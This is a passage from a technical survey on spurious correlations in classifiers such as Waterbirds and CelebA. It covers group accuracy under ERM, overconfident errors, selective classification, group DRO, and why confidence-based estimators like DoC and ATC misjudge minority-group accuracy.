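If the exceptions are nearly as hard to separate as the full data, r is close to 1 and the upper bound forces the background weight, w_bg, toward zero. As the exceptions become rarer, r shrinks and the lower bound approaches 1. Reversing the background lowers an example's margin by 2w_bg, so an example with a margin of 1 is misclassified if w_bg is above 0.5. The lower bound guarantees that w_bg is above 0.5 when r is below 1/16, but it is negative and therefore uninformative when r is above 1/4.

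The theorem is about linear classifiers, but Nagarajan and colleagues apply the same argument to networks. When they added a coloured line to CIFAR-10 images, with a colour that correlated with the class only in training, a ResNet lost at least 10 points of accuracy at test time. In another test, they tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and a few green, with no correlation between tint and animal, and accuracy on green-tinted photographs fell by at least 20 points. A rare attribute can therefore reduce accuracy even when it is uncorrelated with the label. They also prove that a linear classifier ignores the spurious feature in their simple tasks when both skews are absent, but they don't claim this for deep networks on harder tasks.

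Fitting exceptions one at a time works only for the training images. Delzer and Bender note that a large network can reach perfect or nearly perfect training accuracy on a minority group while mainly using the spurious feature, and then fail on new members of the group. A network can classify all 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly without becoming more accurate on the 642 in the test set.

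Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looked for traces of this memorisation by blurring each Waterbirds training image and checking whether a fully trained network's prediction changed. It changed for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, against 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar interprets the predictions that changed as memorised. But the network could also have recognised these birds by their bills, since the blur removes such fine detail and leaves the coarse structure and colour of forests and lakes. The test does show, for one dataset and one training run, that predictions on the exceptions depend on fine detail much more often than those on the majority.

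### ERM's accuracy by group

Kumar also gives test accuracy for all four Waterbirds groups, for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained by ERM:

| Group | Share of training data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 72.9% | 99.7% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 93.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 77.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 57.3% |

Accuracy is lower for smaller groups. It also depends on class as well as background, since the network is 20 points more accurate on landbirds over water than on waterbirds over land. Its accuracy on the whole test set is 85.8%. Weighting the groups by their training proportions would raise that to 97.0%, which is why papers that use this weighting report such high averages for ERM.

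Other recent figures for ERM's worst-group accuracy vary widely. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists average accuracies of 98.1% for Waterbirds and 95.3% for CelebA beside the worst-group accuracies below. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues took their figures from earlier papers.

| Source | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
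| *Group-robust Sample Reweighting* | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Luo and colleagues | 73.2% | 44.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | 69.1% | 57.6% |
| Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues | 63.3% | 40.3% |
| Kumar | 57.3% | |

All of these results are for ERM, mostly with a ResNet-50, so much of the spread must come from details such as when training stops and how the researchers choose among settings. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of that choice. On CelebA, averaged over many training methods, picking the model with the best overall validation accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 18.6 points below the best possible pick. Picking by accuracy on the worst class, which requires no group labels, narrowed the gap to 5.0 points. They used the second rule for their own ERM figure, which may be why it is more than 10 points above the others on CelebA.

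The same experiments help separate the effect of gender from the effect of blond hair's rarity in ERM's errors on blond men. When Yang and colleagues drew equally many training images from each class, without using the attribute, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.6% to 74.1% on CelebA but only from 69.1% to 70.0% on Waterbirds. Much of ERM's failure on blond men therefore comes from class imbalance, while its failure on waterbirds in the forest is due far more to the background. This agrees with the rough odds calculated earlier from the group counts.

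### Strengthening the correlation

Each standard benchmark has a single level of correlation. In *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2023) built six versions of each dataset to vary the correlation. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 to convergence on each version, balancing the classes during training, and recorded ERM's worst-group accuracy. In CelebA, they varied the correlation only within the blond class.

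| Training correlation | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84.4% | 62.2% |
| 80% | 83.4% | 62.2% |
| 90% | 76.4% | 61.1% |
| 95% | 71.3% | 57.2% |
| 99% | 48.7% | 45.6% |
| 100% | 30.3% | 40.0% |

Accuracy on Waterbirds falls 13 points as the correlation rises from 70% to 95%, and another 41 points between 95% and 100%. The logarithm in the bound of Nagarajan and colleagues, ln(p/(1 − p)), follows a similar pattern. It is 0.8 at a 70% correlation, 2.9 at 95% and 4.6 at 99%, and it grows without limit as p approaches 100%. Removing the last few exceptions from the training set therefore does more damage than you would expect from the small change in percentage.

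Worst-group accuracy started lower on CelebA than on Waterbirds and fell less as the correlation strengthened. Even at a 70% correlation, the network misclassified more than a third of CelebA's worst group, so something other than the strength of the correlation made these faces difficult. Ghaznavi and colleagues mention that some of CelebA's labels are wrong. As the correlation rose from 70% to 100%, average accuracy fell from 93.1% to 66.8% on Waterbirds but only from 93.6% to 93.2% on CelebA, because blond men are so rare in CelebA's test set.

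### What pretraining changes

Nearly all of these networks start from weights learned on ImageNet, and this pretraining seems to affect which features they can recognise more than which ones they end up using. *HSFM* (2026), a method for retraining classifiers, is based on the observation that pretrained features can remain informative even when ERM does badly on minority groups. The failure then often lies in the decision rule learned on top of those features.

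Ghaznavi and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with a 100% correlation, so the training data contained no waterbirds on land. The network got 30.3% of its worst group right. When they kept its features and retrained only the last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group, it got 83.3%. On CelebA, the same step raised the figure from 40.0% to 74.4%. The information needed to tell the birds apart must already have been in the features, probably in part from ImageNet.

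Yang and colleagues found the same pattern on average. In datasets dominated by spurious correlations, balancing the data used to train the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points, while balancing the data used to learn the features lowered it by 0.3 points. But the features aren't always good enough. Where the main problem was a rare attribute value, balancing the last layer's data gained nothing, and balancing the data for the features gained 1.1 points.

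Worst-group accuracy also depends on pretraining. Starting weights learned with class labels usually gave better worst-group accuracy than weights learned without them, and Yang and colleagues found consistent gains from larger and more varied pretraining datasets. Pretraining alone can introduce the spurious correlation. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) tested CLIP on Waterbirds without further training, and the ViT-B/32 model correctly classified only 34.6% of landbirds on water. Its reliance on the background must come from the captioned photographs it was pretrained on, where birds on water are presumably mostly waterbirds.

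### Why the errors are confident

When the attribute dominates the output, wrong predictions usually come with high confidence, not the confidence near 50% that would signal doubt. The output h is a sum, and for a network trained with the usual logistic loss, the probability of "waterbird" is 1/(1 + e^(−h)). A misleading background contributes as much to the sum as a helpful one, but with the opposite sign. If it far outweighs the bird, h is large in magnitude and has the wrong sign, so the network assigns a high probability to the wrong class. Yang and colleagues likewise conclude from their framework that an attribute associated with a class in training raises confidence in that class wherever the attribute appears.

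In an invented example, half the birds are waterbirds. The bird adds an average of 2 to h if it is a waterbird and −2 if it is a landbird, with a standard deviation of 2 because some birds are clear and others are blurred or half hidden. A water background adds 3 to h and a land background subtracts 3. The background matches the bird in 95% of the source images.

| | Background fits | Background doesn't fit |
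|---|---|---|
| Average output toward the correct class | 5 | −1 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 31% |
| Average confidence | 97% | 80% |

On the exceptions, where the background suggests the wrong class, the model's average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 49 percentage points. Its confidence averages 82% when it is wrong and only 74% when it is right, because a right answer requires the bird's features to outweigh the background's, and they usually do so by a small margin.

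Over the whole source, this classifier is right 96% of the time, and its average confidence is also 96%. These figures match because the classifier gives each feature almost exactly the weight that the source data support. A 95% correlation corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, or log-odds of about 2.94, and the background adds 3. The bird's contribution equals the log-odds that the data support. The classifier is therefore very nearly the best possible one for the source data and nearly perfectly calibrated on them, but it is badly over-confident on the exceptions. An estimate based on its average confidence would count many of those errors as correct answers.

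The example assumes that the bird is only partly informative, a case Nagarajan and colleagues set aside. If shape fully determines the label, the best classifier makes no such errors, and the skews keep ERM from finding it. Long training then adds to the confidence. Once every training image is classified correctly, scaling up all the weights still lowers the loss. In the two-feature task, the length of the weight vector grows without limit, although the background weight levels off. Doubling every weight in the example wouldn't change any predictions, but confidence in the wrong class for an exception with h = −1 would rise from 73% to 88%.

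### Leaving out the least confident predictions

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested how confidence relates to correctness within each group. In selective classification, a classifier gives no answer when its confidence is below a threshold, and someone else, such as a doctor, decides instead. Coverage is the share of examples the classifier answers. If confidence is a good guide to correctness, accuracy on the answered examples should rise as coverage falls.

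For two classes they define confidence as ½ ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability given to the predicted class, so it is 0 at p = 50% and 1 at p = 88%. The margin of an example is its confidence if the prediction is right, and minus its confidence if it is wrong. Confident errors are then far to the left of the distribution of margins and confident correct answers far to the right, and raising the threshold removes a widening strip around zero. With F(m) for the share of margins below m, accuracy at threshold τ is

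A(τ) = [1 − F(τ)] / [F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)].

"Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups" evaluates standard ERM models on five datasets. It uses ResNet-50 for photographs, DenseNet-121 for X-rays and BERT, a language model, for text. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage (the share of examples a model answers) fell, but accuracy on the worst groups did not follow the same pattern.

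| Dataset | Task | Worst group | Its accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond or not | Blond men | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Waterbirds on land | Mixed: rises, then falls |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung or not | Patients with fluid but no support device | Mixed: rises, then falls |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Toxic comments that mention Christianity | Mixed |
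| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | "Neither" pairs with a negation word | Rises slowly |

On CelebA, the more confident the network is about a blond man's hair color, the more likely it is to be wrong. On MultiNLI, accuracy on the worst group rises with confidence, but less than it does on other groups. When the network classified only the 50% of examples it was most confident about, instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the next-worst.

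Jones and colleagues subsampled the X-ray training data so that the presence of a support device matched the diagnosis in 90% of cases. Their dataset differs from the CheXpert version used in ODP-Bench. One such device, the chest drain, treats fluid around the lung, so the patients without one include those not yet diagnosed or treated, for whom a correct reading matters most.

Some loss to the worst group might be unavoidable if the classifier makes more errors there. Jones and colleagues therefore compared each classifier with a reference that leaves out the same numbers of right and wrong answers at each threshold, but picks them at random regardless of group. Worst-group accuracy was well below this reference, so leaving out uncertain predictions helped more in groups where accuracy was already high. Measuring confidence instead by how much the output varies when parts of the network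 are switched off at random gave similar results, with a clearer decline on Waterbirds.

### Accuracy below 50% as the turning point

The invented example shows how the CelebA pattern can arise. On the scale of Jones and colleagues, the margins of its exceptions have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Accuracy is 31% over all the exceptions, 18% among those with confidence above 88%, and 9% among those above 98%. Accuracy falls because wrong answers tend to have margins further from zero than right ones, so each rise in the confidence threshold removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

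Jones and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the distribution of margins is symmetric and the logarithm of its cumulative distribution function, F, is concave below the mean, as it is for a normal distribution and for symmetric mixtures of two normals. Then accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if it is at least 50% at full coverage, and falls steadily if it is lower. Raising the threshold can therefore increase a classifier's average accuracy while reducing its accuracy on one group. Their CelebA network had less than 50% accuracy on its worst group, as the proposition requires for accuracy to fall.

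On Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, worst-group accuracy was above 50%, but the margins had a longer tail on the side of confident errors (skewness −0.30 and −0.33). The proposition doesn't apply in these cases, and Jones and colleagues leave curves that rise and then fall as an open question.

Jones and colleagues also derive a condition that a classifier must meet to do at least as well as the random reference on the worst group, when accuracy is above 50% in every group. It compares the other groups with the worst group: the ratio of their densities of margins at zero must not exceed the ratio of their error rates. With Kumar's accuracies and the training proportions of Waterbirds, the ratio of error rates is about 0.06, so the density of undecided predictions in the other groups could be at most about 6% of the density for waterbirds on land. In simulations with normal distributions, the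 condition was rarely satisfied.

The turning point suggests that the CelebA result depends on how one trains and selects the network. The ERM networks with 40% to 47% worst-group accuracy in the recent comparisons should show the reversal if their margins are roughly symmetric, but the network from Yang and colleagues, at 57.6%, should not. Nobody seems to have made that comparison, though it would take little work.

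### How much over-confidence these results establish

The curves depend only on the order of the confidences, so they can't be used by themselves to measure how far confidence exceeds accuracy. With two classes, though, confidence is never below 50%, so predictions must be over-confident on any group where accuracy is below 50%. The CelebA network of Luo and colleagues has 44.6% accuracy on the worst group, so the gap there is at least 5.4 points. For blond men in the results of Jones and colleagues, accuracy also falls as the confidence threshold rises. Predictions with confidence above 88% are right less than half the time, so the gap among them is at least 38 points.

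Accuracy alone does not establish that ERM networks are overconfident on waterbirds on land, where most recent ones are right 57% to 75% of the time. In the margins that Jones and colleagues plotted, the worst group of every dataset, including Waterbirds, has disproportionately many confident errors. But these measurements are from 2020 and use one training recipe per dataset, and on MultiNLI confidence was still a useful guide within the worst group. This evidence does not show that ERM is severely overconfident on every minority group.

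Wrong labels may also inflate the count of confident errors, since a correct prediction is counted as an error when the label is wrong. Jones and colleagues investigated an odd drop in accuracy on MultiNLI for a differently trained model. They inspected 20 of the model's most confident examples in the affected groups and found that 17 had incorrect labels.

### Training with group DRO

That model came from group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues developed for these benchmarks. Instead of the average loss over all examples, group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

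minimise over θ: max over g of (average loss on group g),

where θ stands for the network's parameters. Switching abruptly from one group to another would make training unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight for each group. A group's weight goes up when its loss has been high, and every step uses all the groups in proportion to their weights. A rule based on the background can't achieve a low value of this objective, because two of the four groups contradict it.

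A large network can also memorise the 56 waterbirds, bringing the loss on them to almost nothing. Delzer and Bender point out that low training loss on the worst group then guarantees little about performance on new images. Group DRO therefore usually needs regularisation. Jones and colleagues used much smaller training steps for group DRO than for ERM, and set weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to 1 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, compared with 0.0001 for ERM on both.

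*Group-robust Sample Reweighting* lists the resulting accuracies beside those for ERM:

| Dataset | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | Group DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.0% | 92.1% | 89.9% |

The CelebA row also shows that wrong labels can't explain most of ERM's errors on blond men. Group DRO gets 88.9% of its worst group right when scored against the same labels.

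When Jones and colleagues repeated their experiment with group DRO models, worst-group accuracy rose consistently as coverage fell on all five datasets, including CelebA. It rose about as fast as under the random reference, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The worst group's margin distribution also came to resemble that of the whole dataset, even though the group DRO objective concerns only the loss. The improvement suggests that the reversed relation between confidence and correctness comes from what ERM learns, and not from blond men simply being harder to classify.

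Group DRO requires a group label for every training image, which most datasets don't have. Delzer and Bender tested it and several other corrections on small datasets with very strong correlations, where the validation data were as skewed as the training data. They found that choosing a model and its settings became unreliable with so few minority examples to validate on.

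## Estimates based on the classifier's confidence

Average confidence, DoC, ATC, MaNo and the energy score use no information about the target data except the classifier's outputs. Their error therefore depends on how the classifier's high-confidence errors and low-confidence correct predictions are distributed across the groups.

### The formulas

Let C_S and C_T be the classifier's average confidence on the source validation data and on the target, and A_S its accuracy on the validation data. Average confidence uses C_T itself as the estimate. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, found that this is usually too high for networks trained on ImageNet. They proposed DoC, which treats the fall in confidence as an estimate of the fall in accuracy:

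DoC estimate = A_S − (C_S − C_T).

DoC estimates target accuracy as C_T − (C_S − A_S). It measures over-confidence on the source, C_S − A_S, and subtracts that same amount from the average confidence on any target. A second version uses artificially damaged images to fit a regression that predicts the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence.

Guillory and colleagues tested these estimates on 12 network architectures and several natural shifts, such as sketches and newly collected photographs. The mean absolute error was 9.2 points for average confidence, 7.2 for plain DoC and 5.0 for DoC with the regression. Assuming no change in accuracy gave an error of 23 points. All of the estimates did far worse on ImageNet-A, where the error was 47.6 points for average confidence and 38.9 for DoC with the regression. ImageNet-A is an extreme target because its images were selected by their errors,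 but errors are also unusually common in a worst group.

ATC replaces the average with a count. Garg and colleagues choose a threshold t on the validation data so that

share of validation images with confidence below t = 1 − A_S,

and then estimate target accuracy as the share of target images with confidence of at least t. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of the validation images, t is the confidence that 5% of them fall below. If 12% of the target images fall below t, the estimate is 88%.

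They also tried negative entropy in place of confidence. With two classes, as in Waterbirds and CelebA, both scores rank the images the same way and so give the same estimate. Temperature scaling, a common form of recalibration that divides all outputs by one constant, doesn't change that ranking either, so it has no effect on ATC. It can improve the estimates from average confidence and DoC on these datasets.

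### MaNo and the energy score

Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, start from the assumption that a good class boundary runs through a sparse region of the data, so that mistakes tend to lie close to it. They convert the logits (a network's raw outputs, one per class) for each image into positive numbers p_k that add up to one, and compute

MaNo = [(1/NK) Σ_i Σ_k p_ik⁴]^(1/4)

over N images and K classes. The fourth root doesn't affect the ranking of models, so MaNo ranks them by a plain average over images. With two classes and ordinary softmax probabilities, an image with confidence c contributes (c⁴ + (1 − c)⁴)/2, which rises from 0.06 at 50% confidence to 0.5 at 100%. In that case MaNo is a relative of average confidence that gives extra weight to the most confident predictions.

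Xie and colleagues recognise that over-confidence can spoil such a score. When a network's predictions on the target are not certain enough by their criterion, they replace the exponential in the softmax with 1 + q + q²/2, where q is the logit. This may be a poor choice for two classes. If the logits are q and −q, the favoured class gets a share of ½ + q/(2 + q²), which peaks at 85% when q is about 1.4 and then falls back toward 50%, so a more confident prediction can lower the score. They keep the exponential only when the two logits differ by about 10 on average, which corresponds to a confidence of 99.995%.

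In practice, Xie and colleagues also subtract the smallest entry to avoid negative values. Doing this separately for each image would turn every two-class prediction into 100% against 0%. Yu and colleagues don't report which form of the score they used for their Waterbirds and CelebA networks, so these calculations only suggest a possible reason for MaNo's low ρ on those datasets (0.149 and 0.463). A more basic problem is that the argument for MaNo assumes that errors in the logits don't change the order of the classes much, and a misleading background violates this assumption.

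The energy score, MDE, is a more distant relative. Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation*, give each image a free energy, Z = −ln Σ_k exp(q_k), which is low when at least one logit is large. They then normalise the energies over the whole target set:

MDE = −(1/N) Σ_i ln[exp(Z_i) / Σ_j exp(Z_j)]
= ln N + ln(mean of exp(Z)) − mean of Z.

The second line is a rearrangement of their formula. Adding the same amount to every energy leaves MDE unchanged, so MDE depends on the spread of the energies, not their level. If the energies follow a normal distribution, MDE is ln N plus half their variance. By this formula, MDE's mostly negative correlations with accuracy would require accurate models to have more uniform energies. Yu and colleagues describe MDE as an average energy, which would suggest instead that accurate models have low energies.

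Peng and colleagues also tested targets with unequal class sizes. MDE still estimated accuracy well when the rarest class had at least 0.4 times as many images as the most common one, but its errors were severe at ratios of 0.2 and below. A target made up of a single group contains only one class, so its ratio is zero.

### How errors on different groups cancel

Average confidence, DoC and ATC all give each image a score and average the scores over the target. The score is the confidence itself for average confidence, the confidence plus a constant for DoC, and either 1 or 0 for ATC. Once the source data have fixed the constant or the threshold, an image gets the same score in any target. Let E_g be the average score within group g, A_g the classifier's accuracy there, and e_g = E_g − A_g the estimation error on that group. On a target with group shares β_g, the estimate is Σ β_g E_g and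 the true accuracy is Σ β_g A_g, so

estimation error = Σ β_g e_g.

This identity follows from the definitions and holds for every estimate that averages a fixed score over examples. Subpopulation shift leaves each group unchanged, so the errors e_g stay the same and only their weights change.

DoC and ATC use the source labels to set Σ α_g e_g = 0, where α_g are the source shares. Average confidence also satisfies this equation if the classifier is calibrated on the source. But this is one equation with four unknown errors, so large errors of opposite sign can cancel. Making each e_g zero would require calibration within each group.

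In CelebA, blond men are 182 of the 19,867 validation images. Suppose that an estimate is 0.4 points too low on everybody else and still correct on the validation set as a whole. The error on blond men must then be

0.4 × 19,685 / 182 = 43 points too high.

On a target with no blond men, the estimate would be 0.4 points too low. It would be 4 points too high if blond men made up 10% of the target, 13 points at 30%, 21 points at 50%, and 43 points at 100%. More validation or target images would reduce sampling noise but would not remove this error.

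For a minority group with source share α, the two errors are related by

e_minority = −[(1 − α)/α] · e_rest.

In CelebA, an error of one point on the rest of the images corresponds to an error of 108 points on blond men. Accuracy cannot vary by more than 100 points, so the fit keeps the error on the rest below one point. Waterbirds on land make up 11.1% of the standard Waterbirds validation set, so there an error of one point on the rest corresponds to an error of only 8 points on that group.

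### A model in which ATC is exact

Garg and colleagues prove that ATC, given unlimited source data, can nevertheless estimate accuracy exactly for every strength of a spurious correlation. Their toy model follows the two-feature task of Nagarajan and colleagues. The true feature has the same sign as the label, and its size is uniformly distributed between two positive limits. The spurious feature is either 1 or −1 and matches the label in a fixed share of the source examples. The classifier is linear and gives the true feature a positive weight. In the target, the spurious feature can match the label in any share of examples, but nothing changes within the groups.

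It's easiest to see why with numbers, which are not from the paper. Let the size of the true feature, x, run from 0.1 to 1.1. Give the true feature a weight of 1 and the spurious feature a weight of 0.5, and let the spurious feature mislead in 5% of the source examples. Signing the output so that positive means correct gives:

- majority: x + 0.5, which runs from 0.6 to 1.6
- minority: x − 0.5, which runs from −0.4 to 0.6

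The classifier labels every majority example correctly but misclassifies the minority examples with x below 0.5, which are 40% of the minority and 2% of the source. ATC therefore sets its threshold so that 2% of source examples fall below it. Confidence grows with the absolute output, and no majority example has an absolute output below 0.6, so these are all minority examples and make up 40% of the minority. The threshold on the absolute output is then 0.2, which excludes the minority examples with x between 0.3 and 0.7.

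If the minority grows to 70% of the target, the true error is 28%, and ATC also estimates 28%. ATC's estimate is exact for the majority and is fitted to match the overall error on the source, so by the identity it must also be exact for the minority.

The number of errors is right, but ATC has picked the wrong examples. The classifier's mistakes have x between 0.1 and 0.5, while the examples below the threshold have x between 0.3 and 0.7:

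| Size of the true feature | Share of minority | Classifier | ATC counts it as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 20% | Wrong | Right |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 20% | Wrong | Wrong |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20% | Right | Wrong |
| 0.7 to 1.1 | 40% | Right | Right |

ATC misses the most confident half of the errors, but it offsets them by counting an equal number of low-confidence correct predictions as errors. The general condition for ATC to work, according to Garg and colleagues, is that the target data contain as many wrong predictions above the threshold as correct predictions below it.

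The simulations of the toy model also included average confidence and DoC, and both estimates differed from the true accuracy as the correlation varied. In the worked example, DoC is correct on the source as a whole but about one point too low on the majority. On the minority, it estimates an accuracy of 81% when the true figure is 60%.

The theorem's finite-sample version requires a lot of data when the minority is small. With a 5% minority and a 95% guarantee, it applies only above about 3,500 source examples, and with 10,000 examples the bound on the error is still 10 points. For a minority as small as blond men in CelebA, it would require about 104,000 validation images. These are worst-case guarantees, so ATC could do better in practice.

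Garg and colleagues also point out that ATC can overestimate accuracy if the range of the true feature shrinks. If x runs only from 0.1 to 0.6 in the target, the minority error in the worked example is 80%, but the old threshold gives an estimate of 60%. Shrinking the range changes the groups themselves, so it is not a pure subpopulation shift. Under a pure subpopulation shift, the theorem can fail because of the majority group.

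### Small changes in the majority

Suppose that 3% of the majority examples are confidently wrong, with absolute outputs above 0.6, as would happen if their labels were wrong. The source error rises from 2% to 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 40% = 4.85%, so ATC sets its threshold so that 4.85% of the source falls below it. The minority examples, which make up 5% of the source, are still the only ones with absolute outputs below 0.6, so 4.85/5, or 97%, of them fall below the threshold. ATC therefore estimates the minority error at 97%, although the true figure is still 40%.

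The opposite change makes the estimate too optimistic. Suppose that the classifier gets every majority example right but hesitates on 6% of them, with absolute outputs spread evenly from 0 to 0.6. The source error is again 2%. For a threshold τ below 0.4, the share of the source below it is

0.95 × 0.06 × τ/0.6 + 0.05 × 2τ = 0.195τ.

Setting this equal to 2% gives τ = 0.103. Only 2τ, or about 21%, of the minority now falls below the threshold, because low-confidence majority examples make up nearly half of the 2%.

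None of these changes touches the minority, yet ATC's estimate of its accuracy ranges from 3% to 79%. DoC is never right, but it hardly moves:

| Source majority | True minority accuracy | ATC | DoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the theorem | 60% | 60% | 81% |
| 3% confidently wrong | 60% | 3% | 78% |
| 6% right but hesitant | 60% | 79% | 82% |

CelebA is far from meeting the theorem's conditions. In the toy model, every error is in the minority group, but only about a tenth of the test errors made by Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network on CelebA were on blond men. ATC's threshold on CelebA therefore depends mostly on errors and low-confidence predictions in the other three groups. If the numbers of these two in those groups differ by 0.1% of all faces, the accuracy estimate for blond men is off by about 11 percentage points.

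*Group-robust Sample Reweighting* reports ERM accuracies of 95.3% on all faces and 46.9% on blond men. For a network with these accuracies, ATC's estimate for blond men would be exact only if 97 of the 182 blond men in the validation set were among the least confident 4.7% of faces. That seems unlikely, because Jones and colleagues found many confident errors on blond men. ATC probably overestimates accuracy on this group, though many confident errors on other faces could lower the estimate.

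This can also explain a low rank correlation, because networks that differ only slightly in their confident errors and hesitant answers on other faces can receive very different accuracy estimates for blond men. ATC's ρ of 0.392 on CelebA fits this explanation, but Yu and colleagues don't report the confidences needed to check it.

Waterbirds is closer to the toy model. With Kumar's group accuracies and the standard validation set, about 94% of the errors would be on birds with misleading backgrounds. However, the theorem treats the two classes as symmetric, so that one threshold suits both, whereas the validation set has 466 landbirds on water, with an error rate of 22%, and 133 waterbirds on land, with an error rate of 43%.

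If signed outputs in these two groups follow normal distributions of equal width, and we ignore the few errors in the other groups, ATC would estimate an accuracy of 67% for waterbirds on land, where the true accuracy is 57%. Its estimate for landbirds on water would be 3 points too low, which offsets that error. The bias would be different for a network with a different balance of errors between the classes. This variation across the 30 networks could produce ATC's ρ of 0.219 on Waterbirds, but this too is a conjecture.

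### Why DoC can still rank models on Waterbirds

DoC had a ρ of 0.825 on the same Waterbirds photographs. The invented classifier from the discussion of ERM shows how estimates with large errors can still be in the right order. In that classifier, the bird moves the output in the correct direction by an average of 2, with a standard deviation of 2. The table covers five versions of it, in which the background adds or subtracts between 0 and 4. It compares estimates of their accuracy on the exceptions, where the background misleads, using validation sets with 5% and 50% exceptions. Accuracies and estimates are in per cent.

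| Strength of background | True accuracy | Average confidence | DoC, 5% | DoC, 50% | ATC, 5% | ATC, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| 1 | 69 | 80 | 83 | 76 | 81 | 73 |
| 2 | 50 | 78 | 80 | 66 | 75 | 55 |
| 3 | 31 | 80 | 79 | 56 | 64 | 37 |
| 4 | 16 | 84 | 82 | 51 | 54 | 25 |

Average confidence falls until accuracy reaches 50%. Below that, it rises because the background outweighs the bird and pushes the output further in the wrong direction. The ρ for average confidence over the five classifiers is zero. DoC with 50% exceptions ranks them perfectly, even though its estimate for the last classifier is 35 points too high. With 5% exceptions, DoC's ρ drops to 0.7, and all five estimates lie within 5 points of each other, so small disturbances could easily reorder them.

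The difference comes from A_S, the validation accuracy in DoC's formula. When half of the validation birds have a misleading background, a classifier that relies on the background makes many errors that lower A_S. The standard Waterbirds validation set has this balance and CelebA's doesn't, which would be consistent with DoC's much lower ρ on CelebA (0.369).

It is unclear whether this happened in ODP-Bench, because Yu and colleagues describe their DoC score as a difference between two average confidences and don't mention adding the validation accuracy. If they left it out, the balanced validation set helps DoC much less. In the table's example, ranking the classifiers by C_T − C_S alone gives a ρ of 0.7 with either validation set.

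A balanced validation set also doesn't explain why ATC did so much worse than DoC. ATC ranks all five classifiers correctly in both columns, and its errors are smaller than DoC's in nearly every case. But the five classifiers differ only in how strongly they use the background, while the networks in ODP-Bench also differ in architecture and pretraining, and probably in how many confident errors they make in other groups. The earlier toy model suggests that such differences disturb ATC far more than DoC. When the spurious feature in that model has a weight of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, true minority accuracy is 80%, 60% or 40%, and DoC's estimate is 87%, 81% or 76%. The changes to the majority moved DoC's estimates by at most 3 points, too little to reverse this order, but they moved ATC's by up to 57.

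This advantage depends on the size of the outputs. Multiplying all of them by ten, as long training might do, leaves ATC unchanged but brings DoC's three estimates within about 3 points of each other. The same changes in the majority could then change their order. The greater stability of an average could therefore plausibly explain DoC's result on Waterbirds, but nobody has tested this on the networks themselves.

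Luck is another possible explanation, because ODP-Bench has so few independent networks for Waterbirds. DoC's ρ of −0.752 on CheXpert is also a reason for caution. Such a reversal could arise when accuracy is below 50%, where the table shows average confidence rising as accuracy falls. Yang and colleagues measured 41.7% accuracy on the worst group of their version of CheXpert, but we would need the accuracies of the networks in ODP-Bench to tell whether they were also below 50%.

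## Estimates based on the mix of predicted labels

Average confidence doesn't depend on which classes a network predicts, but the number of predictions in each class can reveal errors. If half of a set of animal photographs show cats and a network labels 80% of the set as cats, at least 30% of its labels must be wrong, however confident it is. COT and COTT use this evidence directly. The nuclear norm and the dispersion score use it indirectly, by giving higher scores to networks whose predictions are spread over the classes.

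*Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) defines pseudo-label shift as the gap between the predicted and true class proportions on the target data, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. This gap can never exceed the classifier's error rate. On corrupted CIFAR images, average confidence gave its worst estimates where the gap was largest.

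Computing the gap requires knowing the target's true class proportions. COT uses the source proportions instead, assuming the two are close. Under limitations, Lu and colleagues state the stronger requirement that the proportions stay constant, although they say small changes do little harm.

### How COT and COTT work

COT takes five steps:

1. Calibrate the classifier on the source validation data with temperature scaling.
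2. Record its class probabilities for each of the n target images.
3. Make a pile of n labels in the source proportions.
4. Give each image one label from the pile, at a cost of one minus the probability that the classifier assigns to that label, and choose the pairing with the lowest total cost.
5. Take the average cost as the estimated error.

The lowest average cost is a Wasserstein distance between the distribution of the classifier's outputs and that of the source labels. It measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into the other.

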